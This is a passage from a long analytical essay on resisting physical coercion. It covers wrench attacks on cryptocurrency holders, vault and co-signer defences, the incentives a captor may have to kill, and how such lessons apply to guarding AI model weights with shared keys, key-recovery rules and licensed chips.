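She also has to arrange the code before anyone threatens her. Clark and Hengartner thought that people should set and reset panic passwords in person, somewhere free of coercion, such as a bank. Otherwise the coercer can skip the password and demand whatever information resets it. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) proves a related result for online voting. In a large class of systems, including all the well-known designs, a voter coerced at the last minute has no defence unless she and the election authorities have agreed on a secret beforehand. The paper examines Loki, a system in which a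 coerced voter signals by giving a false list of her earlier votes. A coercer can defeat this by guessing the true list, because voting habits are predictable. Similarly, a panic PIN made by swapping the last two digits of the ordinary one fails if the coercer knows the rule.

There is little evidence about how well people use these codes under physical threat. Clark and Hengartner called the academic literature on panic passwords "virtually non-existent" and asked for studies with real users. *ARMOR* (October 2026), a paper on protecting stored passwords, suggested a way to add a silent duress alarm to its design but did not test it. Some Bitcoin wallets nevertheless offer a duress PIN.

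Even a perfect panic code depends on how its recipient responds. If a custodian receives the code and calls the sender's mobile to ask whether she's all right, the call reveals to the captor that she used the panic code.

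## Bitcoin holders under physical attack

Robbers have attacked owners of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies for their keys since about 2012, and several hundred of these attacks are on public record. These cases are the largest body of evidence on what happens when somebody uses force to get a digital secret.

A bitcoin is an entry in a public ledger, and anyone who has the matching secret key can sign it over to someone else. Owners keep the key in a *wallet*, which may be a phone app or a small separate device. They also write down a *recovery phrase*, usually 12 or 24 words, from which a new wallet can rebuild the key, so anyone who has the phrase can take the money. Olejnik, a security researcher, contrasts this with a bank transfer, where a large sum often triggers checks and a thief needs an account in somebody's name to receive it. In many cryptocurrencies, nobody can stop a payment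 on request once it has gone out. Robbers also don't have to carry anything away, because they can make the victim enter a passcode and send the money to a wallet overseas (Fortune, 2025).

People in the industry call this a *wrench attack*, after an XKCD comic in which two characters decide it is easier to get someone's password with a $5 wrench than to break the encryption. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) classifies it as a failure of the human and physical layer, because the software works as intended.

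### Counting the attacks

The best-known list of attacks is by Jameson Lopp, co-founder of Casa, a company that helps people split control of their Bitcoin among several keys. In his conference talk *Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks*, Lopp (2025) said he had catalogued about 225 cases. Nearly a quarter were home invasions, and about as many were kidnappings. In about one attack in ten, the attacker and victim already knew each other.

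*Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024), the first academic study of these attacks, drew mainly on Lopp's list. It included only attacks that used force or threats against an owner to take cryptocurrency or the means to access it. It identified 105 such attacks in news reports from December 2014 to October 2023, including 38 burglaries, 24 kidnappings, 23 robberies and six murders.

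| Who counted | Cases | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordekian and colleagues | 105 attacks, 2014 to 2023 | 71% of the 99 with a known outcome |
| Lopp | about 225 attacks, to spring 2025 | 66% |
| Chainalysis | 2024 | 67% |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | 49% |
| Chainalysis | 2026, to late June | 26% |

The last three rows count attempts that ended in a payment. They come from The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026), which reports work by Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments. Chainalysis links the fall to attacks becoming more frequent and less carefully targeted. Some of the fall may also be due to late reporting, since a family that paid quietly this spring may not have told anyone yet.

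The higher failure rate doesn't seem to have deterred attackers. DSHR's Blog (2026) says that the attacks on Lopp's list roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025. For 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Physical attacks against crypto holders, including kidnap and assault, up 75%* reports 72 confirmed cases, and The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* quotes another firm's count of about 60. CertiK (2026), which sells security to cryptocurrency businesses, counted 52 attacks in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the same period of 2025. But attacks fell from 35 in the first quarter of 2026 to 17 in the second, which CertiK says could reflect police pressure, better security or late reporting.

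A 26 percent success rate could still attract attackers, because an attack that costs €20,000 to organise breaks even on a prize of about €77,000. CertiK also describes organisers who recruit young men through messaging apps for a fixed fee. These organisers lose little when an attack fails, so both C and D are small for them in the deterrence condition.

The trend in the number of attacks is less certain than the totals suggest, because researchers count attacks reported in the press. In France, for example, CertiK, which counts only public cases that it can verify, found 33 attacks in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the first half of 2025. The French interior minister, using police records, gave 77, up from 45. The definitions differ, but if the two counts are roughly comparable, CertiK counted 22 percent of the French cases in the first half of 2025 and 43 percent in the first half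 of 2026. Attacks rose by about 70 percent by the minister's figures, while CertiK's count more than tripled. Better coverage may therefore explain much of the apparent surge in France, though a 70 percent rise is still large.

Amounts of money are even harder to compare. *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Chainalysis's figure of $30 million for 2026 up to the summer. CertiK's figure for the first half of the year is $124 million, but it includes unpaid ransoms and money that the authorities froze.

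Lopp said that he probably misses many attacks reported in other languages because his alerts are in English. He also said that the academics had found 672 forum posts about physical attacks, more than three times the number on his list, but that comparison is misleading because only three of the posts were accounts by victims. The academics' interviews are better evidence of under-reporting, since victims had gone to the police over only two of the 11 attacks. But this evidence comes from ten people, too few to justify multiplying Lopp's list by five.

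The interviews also included six incidents of blackmail or verbal abuse, compared with three in all the news reports. The public record probably omits this kind of coercion more often than any other.

### What three captives' cases involved

In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware wallet maker Ledger, and his partner. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency podcast, they cut off one of his fingers and sent it to his associates with a ransom demand. Cyber Security News reported that they wanted €10 million and that rescuers freed both captives. Balland was an expert on protecting keys from thieves, but the security of his own wallet hardly mattered because his captors demanded the ransom from his associates.

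CertiK reports that on 17 April 2026 kidnappers in Malaysia seized a South Korean man on his way from Genting Highlands to Kuala Lumpur and held him for four days. They asked his family for 10 million USDT, a token tied to the US dollar, and reportedly released him for 3 million. The authorities later froze and recovered 2.46 million of it, which was possible because the company that issues USDT can freeze it. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this.

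Lopp described a man in New York whose captors tortured him for what Lopp thought was two or three weeks. The man gave them nothing and eventually escaped.

A switch with weekly check-ins and a two-day grace period would have had a two-in-seven chance of firing during the four days in Malaysia. It would certainly have fired during the New York captivity unless the captors had forced the man to check in. But CertiK warns that attackers can threaten a spouse, parent, child or assistant instead. In that case, as with blackmail, the switch fires only if the owner lets it.

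### What each defence leaves open

The simplest defence is to delay withdrawals. A Bitcoin *vault* does this by splitting a withdrawal into two transactions. The first announces the withdrawal on the public ledger and starts a waiting period, which might last 48 hours. During that period, the owner can send the coins to a recovery address whose key is kept elsewhere. The second transaction can pay out the coins only after the period ends. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes a design in which a program called a watchtower watches for tampering. The design does not protect against mistakes by its operator or attempts to trick the operator. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) adds that a vault is only as secure as the owner's checks on it, since an attacker might convince her that coins are in the vault when they aren't.

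A robber can get past a vault's delay by starting the withdrawal and holding the owner until the delay ends. He can also force her to use the recovery key if it is within her reach. A 30-day delay would be hard to wait out, but the owner would also have to wait 30 days for her own money. The best evidence that delays can work comes from exchanges, the companies that trade and store cryptocurrency for customers. In two of the 105 cases, robbers forced victims to make a transfer through an exchange that held payments for 24 hours. Both victims were free to report the transfer within a day and stopped it in time.

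Another defence is to require signatures from several keys before coins can move. Different people can hold the keys, much like the shares in a 3-of-5 scheme, except that each key signs separately and nobody rebuilds a single secret. Often the owner holds one key and a company holds another. An attacker can still force the owner to sign and then make her ask the company for its signature, using an excuse such as an urgent house purchase. If the co-signer is a friend in the next room, the attacker can threaten them both.

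An attacker can also try to bribe a custodian. Prost concedes that in his original inheritance scheme, a custodian gains by taking any bribe larger than the deposit he expects to lose.

A *duress PIN* makes a wallet do something other than open normally. One version opens a decoy wallet with a small balance, in the hope that the robber will take the money and leave. In *Rubber-hose resistance?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Rusnak (2017) claimed only that such tricks leave the attacker unsure whether to continue, though he always can.

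An attacker who has researched the owner may have little of that doubt. Anyone who knows an owner's Bitcoin address can look up its balance on the public ledger, and French authorities allege that a tax official sold confidential information about cryptocurrency investors to criminals. An attacker who has bought such information won't believe that a wallet holding €2,000 is all the owner has, and he may not believe it even when it's true. Ordekian and colleagues suggest wallets that can produce a false proof of having no money. But once robbers know about these wallets, a true proof won't convince them either.

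The other version of the duress PIN erases the device. This takes a moment, and the robber may think the wallet has broken. But the makers tell owners to keep a recovery phrase, because an owner without one would lose the bitcoin along with the device. A robber who knows this will ask for the phrase.

Neither Ordekian and colleagues nor CertiK sorts cases by the victims' defences, so their data can't show whether people with vaults or duress PINs fared better.

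### The deadly race

All of these defences rest on the assumption that the robbery is over once the robber can't get the money straight away. *The Deadly Race: When Graceful Recovery Makes Coercion-Resistant Custody Worse Than Useless*, a preprint of August 2026, argues that this may be when the robber has most reason to kill. Its author, posting as user1, summarised the argument in *A design bar for coercion-resistant custody* on Delving Bitcoin, a forum for people who work on Bitcoin.

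An owner can prove that she knows a key by signing a message that someone else has chosen, but she can't prove that she doesn't know one. No test can rule out that she memorised it, left a copy in a drawer, or knows a way to reconstruct it. Courts face a similar problem when somebody says a key is lost. *Throw Away the Key, or the Key Holder?* (Hinkes, 2019) discusses jailing such people to put pressure on them.

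Suppose a robber leaves with a device that his technician can open in three days, or after starting a vault withdrawal that takes 48 hours. If he lets the owner go, she can use her recovery phrase to move the coins, or cancel the withdrawal, within the hour. She'll swear that she has no other copy of the key and won't touch the money, but he can't check the first claim and has no reason to trust the second. Since only she can stop him, killing her makes it more likely that he gets the money.

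Let u be the chance that he gets the money if he frees her, and w the chance if he kills her. V is the value of the coins, as in the deterrence condition, and K is what the killing costs him, mostly a longer sentence and a more determined police force. Killing pays when

(w − u)V > K.

In March 2026, robbers near Paris forced a couple in their home to transfer about €900,000 in bitcoin. If the same sum had instead been on a stolen device, with u at 5 percent and w at 60 percent, the left side would be 0.55 × €900,000, or €495,000. For a wallet with €10,000 in it, it would be only €5,500, and few people would risk a murder charge for that.

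User1 concludes that a design should leave the attacker either no feasible path to the money or a decisive one, and "never a slower one". In the formula, u and w are then equal, both zero or both one, and the attacker gains nothing by killing the owner. An ordinary wallet with no protection meets this standard. The couple near Paris lost all their money and had no way to get it back, but the robbers left them alive and would have gained no money by killing them.

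Several popular defences still give a robber a reason to hurt someone. If the owner can cancel a vault withdrawal from her own phone, the robber has to wait longer and she is the person who can stop him. A friend at the scene who can freeze the money is in the same position. User1 objects to erasing the device because that removes the only way to get the money without hurting anyone, which is to take the device and its contents. After that, the robber can reach the coins only through the owner and her backup.

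User1 also coded 352 incidents from a public registry as of 14 August 2026, and published the scripts and search patterns so others could check the work. User1 warns that the results show only a direction, because the sample comes from the media and from survivors, and describes the share of deaths as a minimum. The true share may be higher, since police can investigate a killing without learning that the victim owned Bitcoin, but it could also be lower, since newspapers are much more likely to report a murder than a ransom that a family paid in silence. In a forum reply, user1 drew the preliminary conclusion that keeping one's own Bitcoin already appears to cost more than keeping jewellery, once the risk of theft is included. That conclusion is subject to the same problem with the data.

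### Would robbers really kill?

Few recorded killings look like the race. Two of the six murders in the academic study were revenge by people who had lost money in investment scams. Lopp thinks most of the murders on his list had a personal motive, and that robbers usually avoid killing because police put far more effort into a homicide than into a robbery. CertiK found one murder in the first half of 2025 and one in the first half of 2026, although the share of attempts that led to a payment fell sharply between those periods. If frustrated robbers often killed, the number of murders would probably have risen.

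This is some evidence that K is large for ordinary robbers, but weaker evidence about the race itself. Most of the failed attacks probably left the robber with nothing, which user1's criterion allows. Killings of the kind the preprint describes would require many owners with large sums in vaults they can cancel themselves, and there may not be many such owners yet.

The robber can also keep the owner locked up until the clock runs out, a choice the formula leaves out. The kidnappers in Malaysia held a man for four days, so a 48-hour delay wouldn't have been much of an obstacle to them. But a longer delay means more food, more guarding and a greater risk that a neighbour notices. A robber who would wait out a two-day clock might therefore be tempted to kill the owner if the clock ran for a month. A longer delay is usually a selling point for a vault, but it could make things worse for the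 owner here.

Defenders of vaults also argue that a robber who expects to fail won't come. User1 answers that this is about whether an attack happens, and the race is about what happens once it has. Deaths depend on both. If vaults cut the number of attacks from 100 a year to 30 but raised the chance of death in each from 2 percent to 5, deaths would fall from 2 a year to 1.5. If the chance rose to 10 percent, deaths would rise to 3. Nobody knows the real figures. A single owner who quietly installs a vault takes on the extra danger but can't count on the deterrence, because robbers pick her from a leaked list that doesn't show how she stores her coins.

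The criterion also has a gap, because a robber may kill for reasons other than the money. In the earlier kidnapping example, the police were more likely to catch a captor who released his hostage, so without a ransom he did better to kill. A design that gives a robber no way to get the money passes user1's test but doesn't remove that reason to kill. In the formula, K is then negative, and it makes no difference that u and w are equal.

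### The distant co-signer

User1 does recommend a vault that delays withdrawals, provided somebody far away can cancel them. A wallet that needs the signature of a "genuinely remote" co-signer also passes the test. The robber gains nothing by killing the owner, because the distant person can still move the coins or refuse to sign, and her death might even speed up the response. Whether the robber can reach that person matters much more than the length of the delay.

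This seems to be a good answer to the race, but only if the co-signer doesn't depend on the owner's word, because she will say whatever her captor tells her to. A company could insist on seeing her alone at its office. It must also have a firm rule for what to do when the kidnapper contacts it directly. Balland's associates were far enough away to be safe, but they still received the finger. If a co-signer would give in to such a parcel, the kidnapper has a slow way to get the money. He needs the owner alive to use it, so she may be less likely to die but more likely to be hurt.

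If the co-signer can't release the money under any pressure, a kidnapper who understands this has no use for the owner and may kill her because she is a witness. It would help if he understood it before he took her, so a company offering this service has good reason to advertise its rules. Its customers, however, have good reason to hide that they own Bitcoin, and a sticker on the door explaining the rules would reveal that they do.

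Allowing recovery from a lost key can also undo a wallet's protection. If a wallet normally needs two signatures but accepts one after a co-signer has been silent for six months, an attacker can try to silence the co-signer for that long. Finally, as user1 acknowledges, the owner no longer controls her money alone. Lopp, whose company sells this kind of arrangement, nevertheless told his audience that giving someone else all of one's keys is a much bigger risk than a wrench attack.

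### From coins to model weights

CertiK's report warns that an attack on a founder at home can become a crisis for the company if the founder alone controls its funds, its administrative keys or the permission to deploy software. It recommends that boards find out whether any single employee under threat could move assets, change permissions or expose user data. An AI company could ask the same about an engineer who can export weights. The engineer wouldn't need to be famous to be a target. Bentham's Gaze's *$5 Wrench Attacks* (2025), a summary of the academic study by the researchers who conducted it, says that attackers picked some victims, including engineers at cryptocurrency companies and specialist academics, only because their jobs suggested that they owned cryptocurrency.

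The race can also happen at an AI company. Suppose its servers hold every request to export weights for 48 hours, and the engineer who made the request can cancel it. A coercer who forces her to make one must wait, and he may have a reason to kill her so that she can't cancel. If a colleague in another city can also cancel, killing her doesn't prevent that. The company should make sure that potential coercers know this.

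A bitcoin owner who is freed before the robber uses her key can move the coins to a new address if she still has her recovery phrase, which makes his key useless. An engineer forced to hand over model weights, however, can't do anything to the copy once it has left the building. Her coercer therefore doesn't need to act before she does, and his only reason to kill her is that she can identify him.

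That makes an easy theft safer for her but much worse for everyone else. User1's criterion accepts a decisive path because the holder loses her own money and may reasonably prefer that to losing her life. If model weights are stolen, the public loses too. An AI company therefore can't responsibly choose the equivalent of a wallet with no protection, and has to aim for the other acceptable design, in which a captured employee can't deliver the weights at all.

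A coercer might want a controller's continued help rather than the file. He might want her to keep a system running for him for weeks, lift a restriction for one customer, or ignore what a certain account is doing. The Bitcoin cases are a poor guide here because most of them ended with one transfer. Someone who needs continued service has to keep the controller alive, at work and apparently normal, so he would probably use blackmail or threaten her family. Delays don't hurt him much because he isn't in a hurry. But each approval he forces gives her another chance to send a duress signal and her colleagues another chance to notice something. If each weekly approval carried a 10 percent chance of exposing him, his chance of lasting half a year would be about 6 percent.

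The biggest difference may be who the attackers are. The evidence that robbers rarely kill comes from attacks by criminals who fear a murder investigation and hope to make a few hundred thousand euros. A government's agents may fear no investigation once they are home, and the weights may be worth far more to their government than any wallet, so V rises and K falls. But a government that abducts an engineer may also want her knowledge of how to run and improve the model, which would require keeping her alive.

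## AI model weights held under shared keys

A coercer gains little by threatening an engineer who can't deliver a model's weights, and the simplest way to keep engineers from being able to deliver them is to prevent any employee from copying them alone. Later work on protecting weights this way builds on the framework in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

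### Who could extort a key-holder

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, sorted attackers into five classes by money and staff, and scored the chance that a single operation by each class would succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent.

| Attacker | Size of the operation | Extortion | Bribery | Armed break-in |
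|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | one person, several days, $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lone professional | one person, several weeks, $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | ten people, several months, $1 million | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Leading intelligence agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Top agency, highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 4 |

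By these estimates, a crime syndicate that sends armed men to the data centre has less than one chance in five of success, but one that threatens or bribes an employee will probably succeed. Amateurs score low, although RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where a person lives and threaten to stab them. Presumably an amateur could make the threat but wouldn't know what to ask for or how to use it.

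The scores assume an average technology company with basic security, and they count an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so they don't mean that a kidnapping would obtain the weights 60 to 80 percent of the time. RAND calls them rough averages and says the experts disagreed widely about methods that work through people.

RAND's examples of extortion include Ukrainian intelligence officers who were reportedly told to spy for Russia or have their families killed, and exiles around the world whom China has reportedly threatened. Its examples of bribery and persuasion include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who said he had spied purely for money, and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America. RAND also describes how an adversary can create leverage by persuading someone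 to copy one file as a small favour, then telling her it was a serious offence and threatening to turn her in unless she continues.

### How many people a coercer has to reach

RAND proposed five levels of security, one for each class of attacker. The third is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. At that level, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, have to approve every full copy of the weights, and no more than 20 people can make copies. At the fourth, any change to the software that guards the weights waits at least 24 hours so that colleagues can see and block it. At the fifth, nobody works on the system alone.

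When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it said it had introduced two-party authorisation for access to model weights. RAND's third security level includes two-person approval, but a company can adopt that measure and still lack many of the others at that level.

RAND's third level also includes an option that limits how fast the weights can be stolen, even if a captive cooperates fully. The servers let researchers run any code on the weights but send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, the 140-gigabyte model that would be copied out of an office in twenty minutes would take 40 years. RAND cautions that a compressed copy with four bits per weight may work nearly as well, which would cut the time to ten years.

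Shared keys matter when a company has to move a whole model, for example to a new data centre. The key can be split so that any k of n people can rebuild it, or kept inside a sealed device that acts only when k people have each signed the request. The sealed device is safer because a rebuilt key exists in one place for a while, and anyone there can copy it.

Suppose a coercer needs k signatures and has to seize all k signers on the same night. Each attempt costs him 10 and has a 60 percent chance of getting a signature without raising the alarm. If the weights are worth 100 to him, he expects to gain 50 when he needs one signature and 16 when he needs two, but to lose about 8 when he needs three. A state that values the weights at 1,000 still expects to gain 186 when it needs three signatures, and it doesn't expect a loss until it needs six.

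Requiring six signatures would be a nuisance in ordinary work, and an alarm can deter coercion nearly as well. If the first seizure warns the other key-holders, and the attacker's chance with each of them falls to 20 percent, he gets three signatures only 2.4 percent of the time. Even the state would then expect a net loss from trying. The main reason to keep key-holders in different cities is to make this warning useful, since a gang that finds them all in one place, such as a company retreat, can seize them together.

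The calculations assume that an attacker has to threaten everyone whose signature he needs. He could instead force one engineer to ask the others to approve an urgent transfer, as he could with a Bitcoin co-signer. If they usually approve whatever she sends them, requiring three signatures protects the weights little better than requiring one.

### When key-holders disappear

RAND's highest security level includes what it calls an irrecoverable key policy. The company keeps no way to recover the keys that protect the weights, so if someone loses a key, "those data are lost forever". This also means an attacker cannot force anyone to reset a key. The same level calls for bodyguards and counterintelligence support for executives and people who handle sensitive material, to make them harder to threaten or extort. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level, and that doing so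 would probably require help from national security agencies.

The policy's drawback is that the company loses the weights if too many key-holders die or vanish. Suppose each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year. If all five must sign, the yearly risk of losing the weights is 4.9 percent. If any three can sign, it is about one in 100,000, though a single plane crash could kill three of them at once. Ordinary backups don't help, because they are encrypted with the same key.

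A company that loses a model but still has its data and code can train it again. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A company can't get a stolen copy back at any price, so it seems reasonable to accept some risk of losing the model in order to make theft harder. The exception is when the threat is a saboteur, who could destroy a model under a three-of-five rule by killing three keyholders.

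Cryptocurrency owners face the same choice, and for them losing keys may be a bigger problem than theft. *Paralysis Proofs* (Zhang, Daian and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that lost keys have made about 4 million bitcoins unreachable, while thieves have taken about 980,000 from exchanges. It proposes normally requiring every owner's signature and lowering the requirement only when an owner is really gone.

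1. One owner accuses another of having disappeared. A sealed part of a computer's processor, which even the computer's owner can't read, then prepares two transactions.
2. The first sets aside a tiny sum, called a life signal, which the accused can spend at any time with her own key.
3. The second would move the whole fund to an address that needs only the other two owners' signatures. It has to spend the life signal as well, and it can't do that until about 24 hours after the first.
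4. If the accused spends the life signal in time, the second transaction becomes invalid and she stays. If she doesn't, the other two can complete it and remove her.

Zhang and colleagues successfully tested both outcomes on Bitcoin's test network. They also proved that the other owners can't remove an owner who is still there, even if they all conspire, assuming she can always reach the blockchain.

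A rule that removes any keyholder who doesn't answer an accusation within a day can help a coercer, because a captive can't answer. Suppose three people control a model's weights under this rule, and all three must sign to release them. A coercer takes the first one's phone and locks her in a cellar, then forces the second to accuse her. A day later, releasing the weights takes only two signatures. The coercer then locks up the third person and forces the second to accuse him as well. After another day, the second person can release the weights alone.

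Suppose three people hold keys to a model's weights and all three must sign to unlock them, but a rule meant for accidents lets one sign alone if the other two don't answer. An attacker who would otherwise have to force all three to sign now has to force only one and keep the other two from answering. If a threat makes a keyholder sign 60 percent of the time and an attempt to silence one works 90 percent of the time, the rule raises his chance of success from 22 percent to 49 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. Killing the two would work as well as locking them up, so the rule also gives him a reason to murder them.

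Zhang and colleagues also describe a more cautious version for owners who want to survive the loss of only one key. Moving the fund requires three of four signatures, and the sealed processor holds the fourth key, which it uses only after one owner fails to answer. A coercer must therefore always control two people, and his chance of success is about 32 percent. An AI company could go further by allowing a month for the answer and sending someone to the accused person's home as soon as the accusation arrives. It could probably accept the wait, because copies of the model that are already running don't need a new approval.

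### Notice, evidence or weights

The same mechanism could also control a disclosure switch. Zhang and colleagues suggest using it to protect a document so that any of several journalists could open the document if its author were incapacitated or prosecuted by a government. A captor who wanted to keep the document secret would have to make the author answer, but someone who wanted it published would only have to cut off her internet connection. The harm from forcing publication this way would depend on what the document contains.

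The least dangerous thing a switch can disclose is that a key-holder may be under duress. It can alert the other key-holders and the company's security staff, who can suspend her access, refuse her requests and look for her. This doesn't punish the coercer much, but it makes the next signature harder to get, and in the example above that was enough to turn a state's expected gain into a loss. A false alarm means a few phone calls and perhaps an afternoon without her approvals, so the deadline can be hours instead of a week.

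Evidence against the coercer threatens him more, if he minds exposure and the employee he is coercing knows who he is. She may not know, because, as RAND points out, an adversary can invent an employer and a motive that suit her. A man who says he represents a campaign for open AI may work for a foreign intelligence agency. If her file names the campaign, releasing it implicates innocent people, and he may be glad if it is published. It would be better for the switch to send the file to investigators or a few careful journalists, who can check it, than to publish it.

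The third possibility is a threat to publish the weights, aimed at a state that wants the only copy. To carry it out, the company would have to store encrypted copies where its own staff could not stop the release, and replace them with each new model. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among its 38 ways to lose the weights, and gives that method the top score of 5 for both classes of intelligence-agency operation. A company that caps the data leaving its servers at 400 kilobytes an hour seems to have little reason to send the whole model to custodians abroad, since a custodian who leaked the key would expose the weights that the cap was meant to protect.

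Publication may not hurt the coercer, since he gets the model along with everyone else. He loses only if his rivals gain more from it than he does. Suppose the model is a year ahead of anything people can download, and publishing it would give him an advantage worth 60 but do him 120 in harm by strengthening his rivals. His loss from disclosure, D, is then 60. If V is 100 and C is 10, the switch has to fire in time in 56 percent of attacks to deter him.

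The threat deters less as the model's lead shrinks. If downloadable models were only three months behind and these figures shrank in proportion, D would fall from 60 to 15. A coercer might still value the stolen copy at 100, for instance to find weaknesses in the company's products, and the switch would then have to work in 78 percent of attacks to deter him. If he only wanted the lead, V would fall to 25 and the switch would have to work in 38 percent of attacks, but bodyguards who raised C to 25 would deter him without any switch.

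*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) gives a reason to expect threats to publish model weights to weaken with age. Once a developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it becomes cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring. If a holder threatens to publish last year's weights, her captor may be able to build an equivalent model.

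### Would publication be so bad?

Some people think that developers should publish their weights anyway, and they would see less harm in a switch that published them automatically. Anyone can examine an open model, adapt it to a neglected language or run it without sending private data to a company. Open weights also keep a handful of firms from deciding who may use a powerful technology, and they remove one reason for coercion because nobody has to threaten an engineer to get them.

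Opponents answer that a developer can fix or turn off a flawed model on its own servers, but not copies on other people's machines. The people with the strongest reason to train away a model's refusals may also be the ones who least should have it. RAND takes neither side in general. It says the decision should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access, and that guarding particular copies is pointless once a model is public.

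Much of the disagreement is about how much one more open model adds. If people can already download something nearly as good, or will be able to in three months, keeping this one secret prevents little. But three months may be long enough for software companies to fix the weaknesses a new model can find, and a model that is only slightly better overall can be much better at a dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen. Sytsma's argument gives some support to both sides, because falling costs mean that secrecy won't last, but also that more people will want a dangerous capability by the time it ends. A single rule for every model seems hard to defend, and it makes more sense to release the ones whose developers can show that the risks are manageable.

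The dispute matters less for the switch than it might seem. If a model is safe to publish, the company can publish it now, and nobody has a reason to threaten its staff for a copy. If it isn't safe, a missed check-in shouldn't release it. Automatic publication could still protect a harmless but commercially valuable model by deterring a rival who wants sole use of a stolen copy. But publication would also destroy the commercial value of the company's own product, and a company that automates it has to accept that this could happen because a keyholder lost her phone.

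### What a captive can say aloud

None of these protections covers what people know. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the 2024 framework to the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. The study drew on 20 experts in AI and security.

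Some of the most valuable methods take very little information to describe. The experts thought that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A server limited to releasing 400 kilobytes an hour holds back the weights but would still let out about 65,000 words of text in that time. A captive could also describe a method aloud, which neither a lockout nor a requirement for three signatures can prevent.

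Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include extortion among 44 ways to obtain such knowledge, alongside seduction, approaches to former employees, and conversations designed to draw information out. The experts considered methods that work through people the most serious threat, but they worried particularly about staff who disclose information unintentionally. This is not evidence that anyone is torturing researchers for training recipes, and an adversary who can learn a recipe through conversation has little reason to use torture.

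Stolen weights work immediately, but they are only one model. Someone who obtains a method can use it to improve every model he trains afterwards, as long as he has the chips, data and engineers. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen that technique before its inventors published it wouldn't have had a usable product, but he could have made each of his later models more helpful. Other methods lose their value within weeks.

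The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalisation, which means telling each person only what their work requires, so that few people know a complete method. This resembles splitting a key, but a partial leak reveals more. Someone with two shares of a key that needs three knows nothing about the key, while someone who has heard two-thirds of a training recipe may well guess the rest. Stronger protection requires isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. The travel advice that DeepSeek has reportedly given its staff is one such measure, and it shows how much of the burden falls on the people it is supposed to protect.

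A check-in switch can do little against a brief abduction. An engineer who disappears on a Friday evening and is home by Saturday will send Sunday's code on time, and her captor may have persuaded her that it is safer to say nothing. If she does report it, her colleagues can replace any key she gave away, but her captor will still know whatever else she told him. They can only find out what that was and plan for him to use it.

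A coercer who learns the method still needs computing power to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an adversary without enough may only be able to sell the method to someone who has it. Although controllers can't lock up a method, manufacturers can build chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run.

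## Phones and AI chips that lock without renewal

Many people already carry a simple lockout switch, since an iPhone restarts itself if nobody unlocks it for three days. Apple introduced the feature in 2024 with a seven-day limit and shortened it in the next version of its software, according to MacRumors (2024).

The restart protects the owner's data by clearing encryption keys from the phone's memory. An iPhone stores data encrypted, and a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, protects the keys. Typing the passcode for the first time after the phone starts unlocks those keys, and some of them stay available even while the screen is locked. This allows a locked phone to show a caller's name, but it also allows someone who finds a flaw in the lock screen to read the data without the passcode. After a restart, the phone can show only the caller's number until someone enters the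 passcode.

Police often keep seized phones switched on and offline while they wait for a warrant or for a tool that can break in. In late 2024, the news site 404 Media reported on a law-enforcement document that described seized iPhones restarting by themselves. The document attributed this to wireless signals from phones running iOS 18, which supposedly made older phones restart too. *Reverse Engineering iOS 18 Inactivity Reboot* (naehrdine, 2024) examined Apple's code and found that explanation implausible. The Secure Enclave tracks the time since the last unlock and signals the main processor after 72 hours, which triggers a restart. If the phone keeps running, the system deliberately crashes to force one. Forensic companies responded by offering to extract data within 24 hours.

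An investigator who needs four days to get a warrant would have met the old seven-day limit but misses the new three-day limit by a day. She can postpone the restart only by breaking into the core of the operating system before the deadline.

Apple could probably set such a short limit because a false trigger barely inconveniences the owner. She only has to type her passcode, and every ordinary unlock counts as a check-in. But the timer only protects her data from someone who has the phone without her. A captor who has both can force her to unlock it, and once the phone has restarted, that may be his easiest way to get the data.

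### A licence for every chip

Offline licensing would apply a stricter version of this to AI chips. A chip would work only while it had a valid digital licence, which it would check without contacting anyone. Two reports proposed this in January 2024, one by Kulp and colleagues at RAND and the other, *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers. The aim was to make smuggled chips useless and so help the United States enforce its export controls. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a version that a manufacturer could add by updating the firmware, the basic software that runs a device.

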